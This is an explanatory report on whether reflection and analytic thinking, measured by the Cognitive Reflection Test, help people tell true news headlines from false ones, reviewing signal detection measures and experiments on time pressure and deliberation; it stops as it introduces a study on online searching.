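# Does reflection protect people from false arguments, including those made by AI?

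## What do reflection and truth discernment mean, and how are they measured?

Reflection, which psychologists also call deliberation, means thinking a claim or an argument through instead of accepting one's first response to it. Much of the research on why people believe false news is about whether thinking harder makes people's beliefs more accurate. It could, because many false claims are plausible only at first glance. But thinking harder also gives people time to find excuses for a claim they would like to believe. And when a claim comes with a long, well-made argument, careful thought could lead people to side with whoever argues best, even if the claim is false. Such arguments used to take a skilled writer some effort, but AI systems now produce them on request.

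To test whether reflection protects people from false arguments, researchers need to measure how much a person reflects and how well that person tells true claims from false ones. Psychologists have argued at length over how to measure both.

### A first response and a possible correction

Psychologists often divide thinking into a quick, nearly effortless kind, usually called System 1 or Type 1, and a slow kind that takes concentration, usually called System 2 or Type 2. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) illustrates the quick kind with someone who recognises a maths teacher entering the classroom, which happens at once whether or not the person is clever, alert or interested. Its example of the slow kind is finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places (138.43), which requires knowing a method and carrying it out.

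Reflection matters most when the quick process gives a wrong answer. In Frederick's best-known example, people have to work out the price of a ball. They know that buying it together with a bat comes to $1.10, and that the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents. One step of checking rules that out, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05, or 5 cents.

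According to the two-process account, people who answer "5 cents" usually thought of "10 cents" first and corrected it, while people who answer "10 cents" kept their first response. Frederick found evidence of this on his answer sheets, where some people had crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents and nobody had done the reverse. Similarly, when a headline feels true, a reader can either move on or stop to ask whether it could be true.

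Quick responses are accurate most of the time, and slow thinking can also go wrong, as *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026) points out. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the distinction between fast and slow thinking only to describe two ways of thinking, and this report relies on it only in that sense. The evidence does not support two separate mental systems, one always fast and emotional and the other always slow and unemotional.

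### The Cognitive Reflection Test and its neighbours

Frederick added two more problems of the same type to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The correct answer is 5 minutes, though 100 is tempting. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, when did it cover half the lake? The correct answer is day 47, though 24 comes to mind first. In Frederick's combined sample of 3,428 people, most of them students at American universities, the average score was 1.24 out of 3. A third solved none of the problems and 17% solved all three.

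He says the test measures the ability or disposition to resist reporting the first response that comes to mind. The ability and the disposition are different, because someone may be able to reflect but seldom do it. Misinformation researchers generally use CRT scores to measure analytic thinking, which covers both.

Two other traits sound similar to this one. The first, need for cognition, is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire that asks how much people agree with statements such as "the notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me". It is only weakly related to CRT scores. Frederick found a correlation of 0.22 (on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and Weatherhead and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 with newer versions of the test. So people who say they enjoy thinking are only slightly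 more likely than others to catch the error about the ball.

Actively open-minded thinking is the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view and changing the view when that evidence is good. High CRT scorers tend to show more of it, but a person could solve every problem on the CRT and use the same skill only to find flaws in claims from the other political side. Much of the dispute over what reflection is good for is about whether reflective people do this.

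### What else does the test measure?

The CRT partly measures arithmetic skill. In *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, Sinayev and Peters (2015) separated two steps in solving a CRT problem, checking the tempting answer and calculating the correct one. They counted people who gave the tempting answer as failing to check, and people who gave any other answer, right or wrong, as having checked. In two studies, the first with 1,413 people, they found that skill at calculation predicted better decisions, such as more consistent estimates of risk. Checking predicted nothing further once they accounted for calculation. Part of the reason may be that checking the tempting answer itself takes arithmetic, as Sinayev and Peters note. They also cast doubt on one of Frederick's arguments. He had reported that people do better on a similar problem without an obvious lure (a banana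 and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more), but later researchers found that 58% of people got that one wrong too.

Two other critics, Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel, had claimed that the CRT is nothing more than a maths test. They then joined Frederick and others to design a study that could settle the question, reported in Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*. The team gave 4,407 people eight CRT problems and eight ordinary maths problems of similar difficulty. Scores on the two tests correlated strongly, at 0.75. Even so, the CRT better predicted people's beliefs (about evolution, religion, the paranormal and profound-sounding nonsense), their choices about delay and risk, and their answers to trick questions that involve little or no maths. The maths test was the better predictor of only the fourth outcome,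 numerical skill.

Next the team told participants which problems they had missed and let them try again. This removed the need to notice their own errors without making the maths easier. Average scores rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, and the corrected scores were worse at predicting choices and answers to the trick questions, as we would expect if the original scores had measured spontaneous reflection. But the second chance made no overall difference to how well scores predicted beliefs. This is a problem for that interpretation, because beliefs are the outcome in the study most similar to judgments of news. Meyer and colleagues did attribute the link with beliefs to reflection using a separate statistical model, but they concede that their strongest claims depend heavily on corrections for the unreliability of short tests. The CRT therefore measures more than arithmetic, but it is less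 certain how much of its link with true beliefs comes from reflection.

CRT scores also partly reflect general ability. Among Frederick's respondents, they correlated 0.44 with scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and 0.43 with scores on a 12-minute intelligence test that employers use. If high scorers do better at some task, that doesn't show that stopping to think helped them, because they might have done just as well in a hurry.

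The last complaint is that many people already know the problems, and someone who remembers the trick does not need to reflect. The bat-and-ball problem has appeared in bestsellers, newspapers and introductory psychology courses. *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?* (Haigh, 2016) found that 51% of 142 online volunteers had seen at least one of the test's three problems. Those volunteers averaged 2.36 correct answers, while the rest averaged 1.48. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Stieger and Reips, 2016) found that 44% of 2,272 people had met such problems before and that these people scored higher. They were also younger and better educated, so remembering the answers may not explain the whole gap.

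Researchers responded with new problems, many of which need little maths. One item on a common replacement, the CRT-2, asks what place you are in if you pass the person in second place in a race. The answer is second, though many people say first. These problems have now become familiar too. Weatherhead and colleagues found that 40% to 74% of their participants had already seen a CRT-2 item, depending on the item. Adjusting the scores for familiarity hardly changed how they correlated with a fresh test, which is some reassurance about older results. But the fresh test predicted people's reasoning about realistic dilemmas better than the CRT-2 did.

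### The headline task

The standard measure of how well people judge news is the headline task, in which they rate the accuracy of true and false headlines. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) used a typical version. Each participant saw 16 true headlines from mainstream outlets and 16 false ones that fact-checkers had debunked. Half of each set favoured Democrats and half Republicans. Every headline looked like a Facebook post, with an image, a byline and a source. Participants answered yes or no to the question "Do you think the above headline is accurate?", then gave their confidence and said whether they had seen the story before. They earned five pence for each correct judgment.

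Researchers select the headlines carefully, and scores depend on the selection. Sultan and colleagues began with a bank of 225 that earlier researchers had pretested. They dropped those that nearly everyone judged correctly or nearly everyone got wrong, then those that favoured neither party, and finally those that many people already knew. *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation* (Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues, 2021) gives this sort of pretest as an example of good practice. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 such experiments, with 256,337 judgments in all, and found that people were right about 68% of the time. That figure applies to pretested headlines in a roughly even mixture of true and false, which is unlike anyone's actual news feed. People's accuracy judgments also don't show what they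 would go on to share or do.

### Discernment and response bias

Truth discernment is how well a person separates true claims from false ones, which is different from how many claims they believe. The simplest measure is a difference score, which is the share of true headlines a person calls true minus the share of false headlines they call true. A person who believes every headline or none of them scores zero.

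Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how people tell faint signals from noise, gives a more careful measure. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, set out how it applies to news. Suppose that every headline strikes a reader as more or less believable. True headlines scatter around one average and false headlines around a lower one, and the two bell curves overlap. The reader calls a headline true if it seems believable enough to pass some threshold. Let H be the share of true headlines that the reader calls true, and F the share of false headlines that the reader calls true. Then

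d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first quantity, d' ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages and measures discernment. A d' of zero means the reader is guessing. The second, c, is the position of the threshold and measures response bias, a tendency to call claims true, or to call them false, regardless of whether they are true. A positive c means the reader leans towards "false", and a negative c towards "true".

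Suppose a reader judges 70% of true headlines and 30% of false headlines to be true. Someone then warns her that the internet is full of fake news, and she judges a new set of headlines.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines called true (H) | 70% | 55% |
| False headlines called true (F) | 30% | 18% |
| Difference score | 40 points | 37 points |
| d' (discernment) | about 1.05 | about 1.04 |
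| c (response bias) | 0 | about 0.39 |

The warning lowered the reader's belief in false headlines by 12 points and in true headlines by 15. The reader became more suspicious of all headlines but no better at telling which were true. A researcher who looked only at the false headlines would miss this and call the warning a success. Sultan and colleagues cite a real experiment in which people seemed to get better at spotting misinformation after an intervention, but had only become more willing to call any news false.

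The difference score also dropped by three points, although the reader's ability to discern hardly changed. Moving the threshold is enough to change the score. A far more suspicious reader, who calls 16% of true and 2% of false headlines true, has almost the same d' as the reader in the table but a difference score of only 14. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2024) recommends using measures from signal detection theory instead, such as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline seems more believable to the reader than a randomly chosen false one. A d' of 1.05 corresponds to about 77%, and guessing gives 50%.

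In this form, the formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. They also give a reader who makes no mistakes an infinite d', so researchers adjust perfect scores slightly. For example, a common rule treats zero errors on 16 false headlines as an error rate of 1 in 32.

Batailler and colleagues use the two measures to separate explanations that a count of correct answers would not distinguish. If people favour their own political side, their c should show a lower threshold for accepting headlines that suit that side than for accepting hostile ones. If reflection helps people tell true from false, those who reflect more should have a higher d', and analytic thinkers do tend to. Both can be true of the same person.

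### When someone is arguing

In a persuasion experiment, unlike in a headline study, a person or AI system argues for a claim that the researcher knows to be true or false. The counterpart of discernment in these experiments is the truth advantage, which is how much more often persuaders succeed when arguing for true claims than for false ones. If persuaders win over 60% of listeners to true claims and 45% to false claims, the truth advantage is 15 percentage points.

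Now suppose the listeners learn to distrust all persuaders, and nobody changes their mind. The persuaders' success rate falls from 45% to zero for falsehoods and from 60% to zero for truths, so the truth advantage disappears. These listeners make the same mistake as someone who calls every headline false. They resist false arguments but also true ones, so anyone who started with a false belief keeps it, however good the argument against it.

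Suspicious people may be worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Puebla and colleagues showed COVID-19 headlines to 634 people at Chilean universities and measured their naïve scepticism, the tendency to reject claims for the sake of being sceptical. The more sceptical participants had lower d' scores and accepted more of the false headlines. The questionnaire asked about distrust of science, government and the official press, so these participants were selective in what they doubted. The study cannot show that distrust caused their errors, but it does not support the idea that being suspicious protects people from falsehoods.

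The truth advantage also differs from discernment in that it depends on the persuader as well as the listener. It can shrink because listeners have stopped checking what they hear or because the persuader has become better at arguing for false claims, and the percentage alone can't distinguish between these causes. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary how much the listeners think while keeping the arguments the same, or vary the persuader while keeping the listeners the same.

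## Are analytic thinkers better at telling true news from false?

Studies, mostly in the United States, have repeatedly found that people who score higher on the CRT tend to be better at telling true headlines from false ones. The difference is moderate, so a person's CRT score is a poor guide to how well they will do.

### Headlines from the 2016 election

The best-known evidence comes from *Lazy, not biased* (2019), in which Pennycook and Rand studied why people believe political fake news, meaning stories that someone made up. On the lack-of-reasoning account, people believe these stories because they don't stop to think, so those with high CRT scores should be less likely than others to believe them. On the motivated-reflection account, people use their reasoning to defend whatever suits their political group, so those with high scores should be more likely than others to believe a false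 story that flatters their own side.

The first study, in January 2017, had 802 American participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small paid tasks. They rated 15 true headlines from mainstream outlets and 15 false ones from the fact-checking site Snopes on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". A third of each set suited Democrats, a third suited Republicans and a third had no political content. One of the false headlines for Republicans was "Election Night: Hillary Was Drunk, Got Physical With Mook and Podesta". Participants later solved seven CRT problems, four of which needed little or no maths. The second study had 2,644 participants and 24 political headlines, nearly half of them new.

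CRT scores correlated with truth discernment at 0.27 in the first study and 0.22 in the second. Adjusting for age, gender, education and conservatism reduced these correlations to 0.22 and 0.19. Most of the difference was in how people judged false headlines. In the second study, the correlation between CRT scores and belief in false headlines ranged from −0.14 to −0.21, depending on the politics of the headline and the reader. For true headlines, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.08. Analytic thinkers therefore believed fewer false headlines but about as many true ones, whereas people who were simply more suspicious would have believed fewer of both.

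The table shows the results for headlines that favored the reader's own side. Pennycook and Rand sorted people into sides by asking whether they would choose Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump if they had to.

| Correlation of CRT score with... | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters' belief in false pro-Democrat headlines | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Trump supporters' belief in false pro-Republican headlines | −0.08 | −0.14 |
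| Clinton supporters' discernment among pro-Democrat headlines | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Trump supporters' discernment among pro-Republican headlines | 0.20 | 0.15 |

All four figures are negative, although −0.08 is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. If analytic thinkers used their skill to defend their side, the first two rows should be positive.

### How big is the difference between people?

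Pennycook and Rand point out that, in research on differences between people, correlations of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 count as relatively small, medium and large. Their correlation of 0.27 is between medium and large by that standard, but it is a weak guide to individuals. Suppose we split people into halves by how analytic they are, and again by how discerning they are. If both scores follow bell curves, about 59% of the more analytic half would be in the more discerning half, compared with 41% of the less analytic half. Guessing from CRT scores which half a person belonged in would therefore be wrong about four times in ten.

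Pennycook and Rand measured discernment relative to the average participant, which shows who did better than whom but not whether anyone was just guessing. In *A light reanalysis of Pennycook, G., and Rand, D. G. (2018)*, Tom Stafford used their raw data to calculate each participant's d', a measure of discernment that is zero for someone who is guessing. As expected, d' rose with CRT scores. But even the people with the lowest scores averaged well above zero, including on headlines that went against their politics.

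Stafford also found that most participants had believed some of the false headlines, even though participants rated them as inaccurate on average. He had counted the false headlines that each person rated as accurate to check a suggestion by Dan Kahan, a legal scholar and leading proponent of the motivated-reflection account, that the data showed nobody falling for fake news.

### What were the analytic thinkers noticing?

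Pennycook and Rand's third analysis gives a clue about how analytic thinkers told true headlines from false ones. For each of the 44 political headlines in the two studies, they calculated the correlation between CRT score and belief, once for Clinton supporters and once for Trump supporters. A separate group had already rated how likely each headline was to be true. The more plausible a headline was rated, the more positive the correlation between CRT score and belief in it. This relationship was very strong (0.80 among Clinton supporters and 0.82 among Trump supporters), and the headline's political slant made no clear difference.

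Analytic thinkers seem to have been more sensitive to whether a story was likely. Judging by plausibility works well when the false stories are far-fetched, as most of these were, because people who invent stories to get attention online tend to sacrifice plausibility. But it would not help with a false story that sounds likely, and it might even make analytic thinkers more willing to believe it. Pennycook and Rand claim only that high scorers used plausibility because it went along with truth in this set of headlines, not that they always rely on it. The set also contained few highly plausible headlines, and the pattern was weaker among the more plausible half, so the data can't settle how analytic thinkers respond to convincing falsehoods.

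### Headlines that are slanted but not invented

Invented stories are only a small part of misleading news. *Beyond "fake news"* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) also tested hyperpartisan headlines, which report real events in a biased or misleading way. According to one headline, Trump had said "stupid things" on Fox and prosecutors were using them against him in court within two hours. Prosecutors did use something Trump had said on television, but the headline calls it stupid without reporting what it was. Hyperpartisan headlines are a harder test for the lack-of-reasoning account because they are less absurd, so motivated readers can more easily justify believing them.

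The study had 1,973 American participants. About half came from MTurk and half from Lucid, a survey company that matched its sample to the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Each person saw ten false, ten hyperpartisan and ten true headlines, without their sources. About half the participants judged whether each headline described a real event "in an accurate and unbiased way". The others said whether they would share it.

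| Correlation of CRT score with discernment | MTurk | Lucid |
|---|---|---|
| True against false headlines | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.30 |
| True against hyperpartisan headlines | 0.14 to 0.38 | 0.08 to 0.30 |

The ranges cover Democrats and Republicans judging headlines that favoured either party. Every correlation is positive, which supports Pennycook and Rand's earlier result. But the correlations are generally weaker in the Lucid sample, which is more representative of the country. Ross and colleagues note that Lucid participants did much worse on the CRT and varied less in their scores, which would weaken any correlation. Even so, it would be unwise to treat the MTurk figures as typical of Americans.

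However, Democrats with high CRT scores were not clearly better than other Democrats at rejecting hyperpartisan headlines that favoured Democrats (−0.04 on MTurk and −0.10 on Lucid, neither distinguishable from zero). Among Republicans on MTurk, higher scorers were also less likely than lower scorers to believe true headlines that favoured Democrats (−0.21). They were still better at telling true pro-Democrat headlines from false ones, because the difference in belief was larger for the false ones (−0.50). Ross and colleagues concede that this pattern is consistent with some motivated reasoning among Republicans.

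The wording of the question is also a problem. When someone answers "no" to a hyperpartisan headline, the study can't show whether they think the event didn't happen or accept that it happened but object to the slant.

### The pooled evidence

The most precise estimate comes from Sultan and colleagues, who pooled 31 experiments. They searched for every study, published or not, in which American adults judged true and false headlines one at a time. The search returned 4,666 results, of which 21 articles were suitable. They obtained the original responses of all 11,561 participants and analysed them in one statistical model, rather than averaging the published results. The model estimated how each trait was related to discernment and to response bias while holding the other traits constant, and it allowed for differences between people, headlines and studies.

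Participants judged 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones correctly, so overall they did not favor either answer. People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) were better at telling true headlines from false ones (coefficient 0.66, 95% credible interval 0.52 to 0.81), and no other trait in the model was as strongly linked to this ability. CRT score was also negatively associated with response bias (−0.19, 95% credible interval −0.26 to −0.12).

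The 0.66 is a difference in d', which averaged 1.19. Sultan and colleagues scaled the CRT scores so that the coefficient compares someone one standard deviation below the average with someone one standard deviation above it. The less analytic person outscores about one in six people on the CRT, and the more analytic person outscores about five in six. The less analytic person has a d' of 1.19 − 0.33 = 0.86, and the more analytic person has 1.19 + 0.33 = 1.52. The response-bias coefficient has the opposite sign to c, so −0.19 means that the more analytic person is more inclined to answer "false". Putting these estimates into the formulas for d' and c gives approximate percentages.

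| | Less analytic reader | More analytic reader |
|---|---|---|
| d' | 0.86 | 1.52 |
| True headlines called true | 69% | 74% |
| False headlines called true | 36% | 19% |
| Correct overall | 67% | 77% |

The percentages are for a typical person judging a typical headline. They are a few points higher than participants' actual scores because headlines vary a lot in difficulty. But the gap between the percentages is about right, and it amounts to roughly two more correct answers per 20 headlines.

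About three quarters of that gap comes from the false headlines. The more analytic reader believes about half as many of them as the less analytic reader does, but only slightly more of the true ones. This is because greater discernment raises belief in true headlines and lowers belief in false ones, while the tendency to judge headlines false lowers belief in both, so the two effects partly cancel out for true headlines. This explains why studies repeatedly find a clear link between CRT scores and disbelief in falsehoods, but a weak or inconsistent link with belief in truths. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), for example, people with higher scores believed fewer false headlines about the pandemic, but their scores were unrelated to belief in true ones.

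The pooled estimate has some weaknesses. Eight of the 31 studies had no CRT scores, and Sultan and colleagues filled the gaps with the average, so those studies add almost nothing to the estimate. In a separate analysis, participants recruited through MTurk had a d' 0.60 higher than those recruited through Lucid, a difference nearly as large as the gap between the two readers in the table. Sultan and colleagues suggest that MTurk participants may be more attentive or more used to this kind of task. They also found that participants' own politics affected response bias slightly more among analytic thinkers, which is some evidence for the motivated-reflection account.

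### Newer studies and other settings

The search for the pooled analysis ended in November 2022, so later studies provide a separate check. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) had 274 Americans judge 80 political headlines, shown as plain text without pictures or sources. The headlines were hard to judge. Participants called only 46% of the true ones and 28% of the false ones true, and the average d' was 0.52, less than half of the pooled figure. CRT scores still correlated with d' at 0.30, so the link does not depend on easy headlines or on clues from the layout. CRT scores had almost no correlation with response bias (0.02), which means that the analytic thinkers in this study were better at telling true headlines from false ones but were not more inclined to call headlines false overall.

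Actively open-minded thinking predicted discernment about as well as the CRT did (0.28). In a second study, 222 people, most of them British, judged claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and both traits were again associated with better discernment.

There is less evidence from the rest of the world, though Hubeny and colleagues write that studies in many countries have found that people with higher CRT scores are better at telling real news from fake. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis from 2025, found greater discernment in American studies than in studies from elsewhere. It attributes the difference to the many Global South countries in the other studies, where earlier research had found more belief in misinformation and conspiracy theories. The 68% accuracy and the average d' of 1.19 are American figures and may not be typical of other countries. The link with analytic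 thinking probably exists outside the US, but it may be larger or smaller.

The link also extends from headlines to full-length articles. In *The role of analytical reasoning and source credibility* (2021), two groups of young adults (292 and 357 people) read such articles, and those who reasoned more analytically were better at detecting the fake ones. A full article contains more for a careful reader to check than a headline does, but also more that could persuade them.

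The results are different for sharing. Ross and colleagues found that high scorers on MTurk were less willing to share false and hyperpartisan headlines, but usually less willing to share true ones as well. Among Republicans, CRT scores had little to do with whether people preferred to share true headlines over false ones. Analytic thinkers do somewhat better in data on real behaviour. *Cognitive reflection correlates with behavior on Twitter* (Mosleh, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) linked Twitter users' test scores to their activity on the site, and higher scorers shared news from more reliable outlets.

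### Do the results apply to ordinary reading?

In almost all of these experiments, half of the headlines are false, but most news that people see is true, which changes how much the advantage matters. Suppose that the two readers from the pooled analysis each see 100 headlines, five of them false, and judge them as they would in the laboratory. The less analytic reader would believe about two of the false headlines and reject about 29 of the 95 true ones. The more analytic reader would believe about one false headline and reject about 25 true ones. Both readers would doubt true news far more often than they would believe false news.

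People would probably not behave this way outside the laboratory, since anyone who knows that most headlines are true has reason to be more trusting. That would change their response bias but not necessarily their discernment. However, the experiments also ask people directly whether each headline is accurate, a question that someone scrolling through a news feed may never consider. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that being asked may have made participants more analytic and objective than usual.

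The choice of headlines could also exaggerate the advantage or hide it. Most of the false headlines come from fact-checkers, who choose stories that have spread widely or seem worth debunking, so they may differ from mainstream headlines in tone and style. A participant who notices the difference could score well without assessing any of the claims. Sultan and colleagues say this difference might explain why people leaned towards "true" in some of the 31 experiments and towards "false" in others. They also found that d' was 0.44 higher in experiments that displayed the source of each headline, so these experiments probably measure, in part, whether people know which outlets to trust.

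### Is it reflection that makes the difference?

A correlation between CRT scores and discernment could arise without reflection, for example from carelessness. People who click through a survey without reading will do badly on both the CRT and the headlines, and a few of them are enough to produce a correlation. Pennycook and Rand checked for this by counting how many tempting wrong answers each person gave (such as 10 cents for the ball) instead of how many correct ones. A careless person has no special reason to give the tempting answer. The results were similar, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main explanation.

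Analytic thinkers might also have seen more of the stories before. When Pennycook and Rand left out every headline that a participant recognised, the correlation between analytic thinking and discernment fell only from 0.27 to 0.24. But this check does not rule out an effect of general political knowledge, which people can have without having seen a particular story.

General ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. CRT scores partly measure intelligence and skill with numbers, and neither Pennycook and Rand nor Sultan and colleagues adjusted their results for intelligence. Both adjusted for education, but that is a weak substitute. Pennycook and Rand argue that the CRT predicts other things, such as religious belief, even after researchers account for ability. But they accept that nobody had yet shown this for news, and that willingness to think may matter less than the ability to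 think.

People who enjoy thinking should be good at telling real news from fake if willingness to think is what matters, but one study found they were only slightly better. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic* (Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) measured this enjoyment, called need for cognition, in a representative sample of 3,025 Italians. Each person sorted six headlines about the war in Ukraine, climate change or vaccination into real and fake. Need for cognition correlated with the number of correct answers at 0.057. After adjustment for education, politics and several other traits, people with the highest possible score got about half a headline more right, out of six, than people with the lowest. The link was about equally weak for all three topics. Six headlines are a rough measure, which would lower any correlation, but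 this one is still very small for a trait that sounds so much like reflectiveness.

Bertolotti and colleagues did not measure cognitive ability, so differences in ability might explain even this small link. Ilis, Ilis and colleagues (2026) write in *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* that need for cognition shows limited or inconsistent links with susceptibility to misinformation once researchers account for ability. But the study they cite, by Hutmacher and colleagues (2024), is about whether people change their attitudes after a correction, not whether they can tell true headlines from false ones. It is therefore still unclear whether enjoying thinking helps people judge news, apart from the ability that often comes with it.

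Even with a perfect adjustment for ability, a correlation between CRT scores and accuracy wouldn't show that analytic thinkers reflect on headlines. The CRT tests how people handle trick questions, and researchers assume that they handle headlines the same way. Some analytic thinkers may stop at a dubious headline and work out what is wrong with it. Others may have better first impressions, perhaps because years of careful thinking have taught them what a false story looks like, and would do just as well if they answered at once. An experiment can separate these possibilities by making comparable people answer quickly in one condition and giving them time to think in another.

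## Does making people deliberate improve their judgments?

People judge headlines slightly better when they have time to think than when they have to hurry. Unlike the link with CRT scores, this can't be due to differences in intelligence or education, because researchers decide at random who has to hurry, or compare the same person's hurried and unhurried answers. But people told to use reason have done no better than people given no such instruction. Searching online for evidence takes more effort, but it has made people more likely to believe false articles.

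### Answering twice

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) used a two-response design, in which people judged each headline twice, first in a hurry and then with as much time as they wanted.

1. The participant memorises a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. Keeping the pattern in mind uses up some of the concentration that deliberation needs.
2. A headline appears, and the participant has seven seconds to say whether it accurately describes something that happened.
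3. The same headline appears again. This time there are no dots to remember and no time limit, and the participant gives a final answer.

The main experiment had 1,012 participants from MTurk. About 60% answered twice, and the rest answered once, with no dots and no time limit. Each person judged 16 political headlines, half of them false, from a pool that Pennycook and Rand had used before. A preliminary experiment with 623 people used politically neutral headlines.

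People believed fewer false headlines in their final answers than in their first ones, while their belief in true headlines hardly changed. The gap in belief between true and false headlines widened by 0.36 log-odds (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.52). For example, if 30% of first answers accepted a false headline, a change of that size would mean about 23% of final answers did. For the neutral headlines, the gap widened by 0.47.

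Deliberation did not measurably change the partisan gap. People were more likely to believe headlines that suited their own party, by about 0.21 in the same units. The estimated change in this gap between their first and final answers was 0.004, but the confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.17, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate change in either direction.

People who answered in a hurry were less likely to believe true headlines that went against their politics than people who answered only once and had time to think. Deliberation therefore helped people accept unwelcome true headlines as well as reject false ones.

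The one-answer group also did better than the other group did on its final answers, though only on headlines that were neutral or went against their politics. Bago and colleagues think the first answer acted as an anchor. If so, comparing the same person's first and final answers understates how much deliberation helps, because some people stuck with a hasty answer they would not have given if they had deliberated first.

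However, the design may overstate the benefit of deliberation. The seven-second limit was the average time people in a pretest took to read a headline, so slower readers may have had to answer before they had taken it in. Some of the improvement could come from finishing the headline rather than thinking about it.

### A time limit on its own

In their 2022 experiment, Sultan and colleagues left out the memory task and varied only how long people had to judge each headline. Of their 760 participants, 378 had six seconds per headline and lost the bonus for that headline if they were late. The other 382 had no time limit.

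The time limit reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%, which is about one more mistake in 32 headlines. Discernment (d') fell from 1.44 to 1.17. Both groups leaned towards answering "false", and the time limit did not clearly change this response bias (difference 0.05, 95% credible interval −0.02 to 0.13). Hurried people therefore believed more false headlines and rejected more true ones.

With more time, Bago and colleagues' participants became more discerning but also more inclined to answer "false", whereas Sultan and colleagues found only the change in discernment. The memory task, the choice of headlines or the second look at each headline might explain the difference. Both experiments found that people discern better with more time, and neither found that it makes them more partisan. The evidence on partisanship is firmer in Sultan and colleagues' experiment, where the estimated effect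 of the time limit on partisan bias was 0.00, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.08.

The two experiments also suggest that analytic thinkers do well in good part because their first impressions are better. In Bago and colleagues' experiment, people with higher CRT scores were already more discerning in their first answers, and their advantage grew when they had time to think. In Sultan and colleagues' experiment, however, the advantage was about as large with the time limit as without it, so it is less certain how much reflection adds.

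Neither experiment shows what happens when people think hard. Sultan and colleagues ran a pilot without a time limit, and half of all judgments took less than seven seconds. Participants without a time limit therefore probably spent little more time on most headlines than those with one. A few minutes of thought might help more, or in a different way.

The results are also less consistent for conspiracy theories. *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2022) tested theories that few people had heard of. Deliberation made beliefs more accurate among people strongly inclined to believe conspiracy theories and among those strongly inclined to reject them, but not among people in between. The improvement among believers is encouraging, because one might expect them to use the time to talk themselves into the theory. It is unclear why deliberation didn't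 help the people in between.

### Telling people to use reason

A website can give its users advice more easily than it can give them a memory task or a deadline. Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, tested advice in four experiments with 3,884 people. They told one group that many people believe reason leads to good decisions, and asked them to rely on reason when judging headlines. Another group got the same message with "emotion" in place of "reason". Three of the experiments also had a control group that got neither message. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true").

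People advised to use reason were no better than the control group at telling true headlines from false ones. Advice to use emotion increased belief in false headlines from an average of 1.20 points above the bottom of the scale to 1.32. Martel and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 10%, but it is only 0.12 points on a scale that spans five points. Neither kind of advice affected belief in true headlines.

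One reason may be that most people think they are already using reason. When participants rated afterwards how much they had relied on reason, on a scale from 1 to 5, the control group averaged 3.90, the group told to use reason averaged 4.14, and the group told to use emotion averaged 2.91. Telling people to use emotion lowered their reported reliance on reason much more than telling them to use reason raised it.

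Even the result for emotion is uncertain. Martel and colleagues found it by pooling the four experiments, an analysis they had not planned in advance. In the experiment with 1,175 participants from Lucid, neither kind of advice had any effect, perhaps because those participants were less likely to follow it. Martel and colleagues also acknowledge that people who have just read that feelings lead to good decisions may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly.

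Other researchers have had more success changing what people share. Martel and colleagues cite an experiment by Effron and Raj in which encouraging people to think deliberately made them less willing to like or share fake news. In another, by Fazio, people were less willing to share fake news if they first judged the accuracy of every headline. But people can decide not to share a story without changing their minds about whether it is true.

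### Searching for evidence

In the experiments described so far, people had little information beyond the headline and what they already knew. In ordinary life, someone who doubts a story can look it up, and many media literacy guides recommend this. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice on Americans in five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021 (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023).

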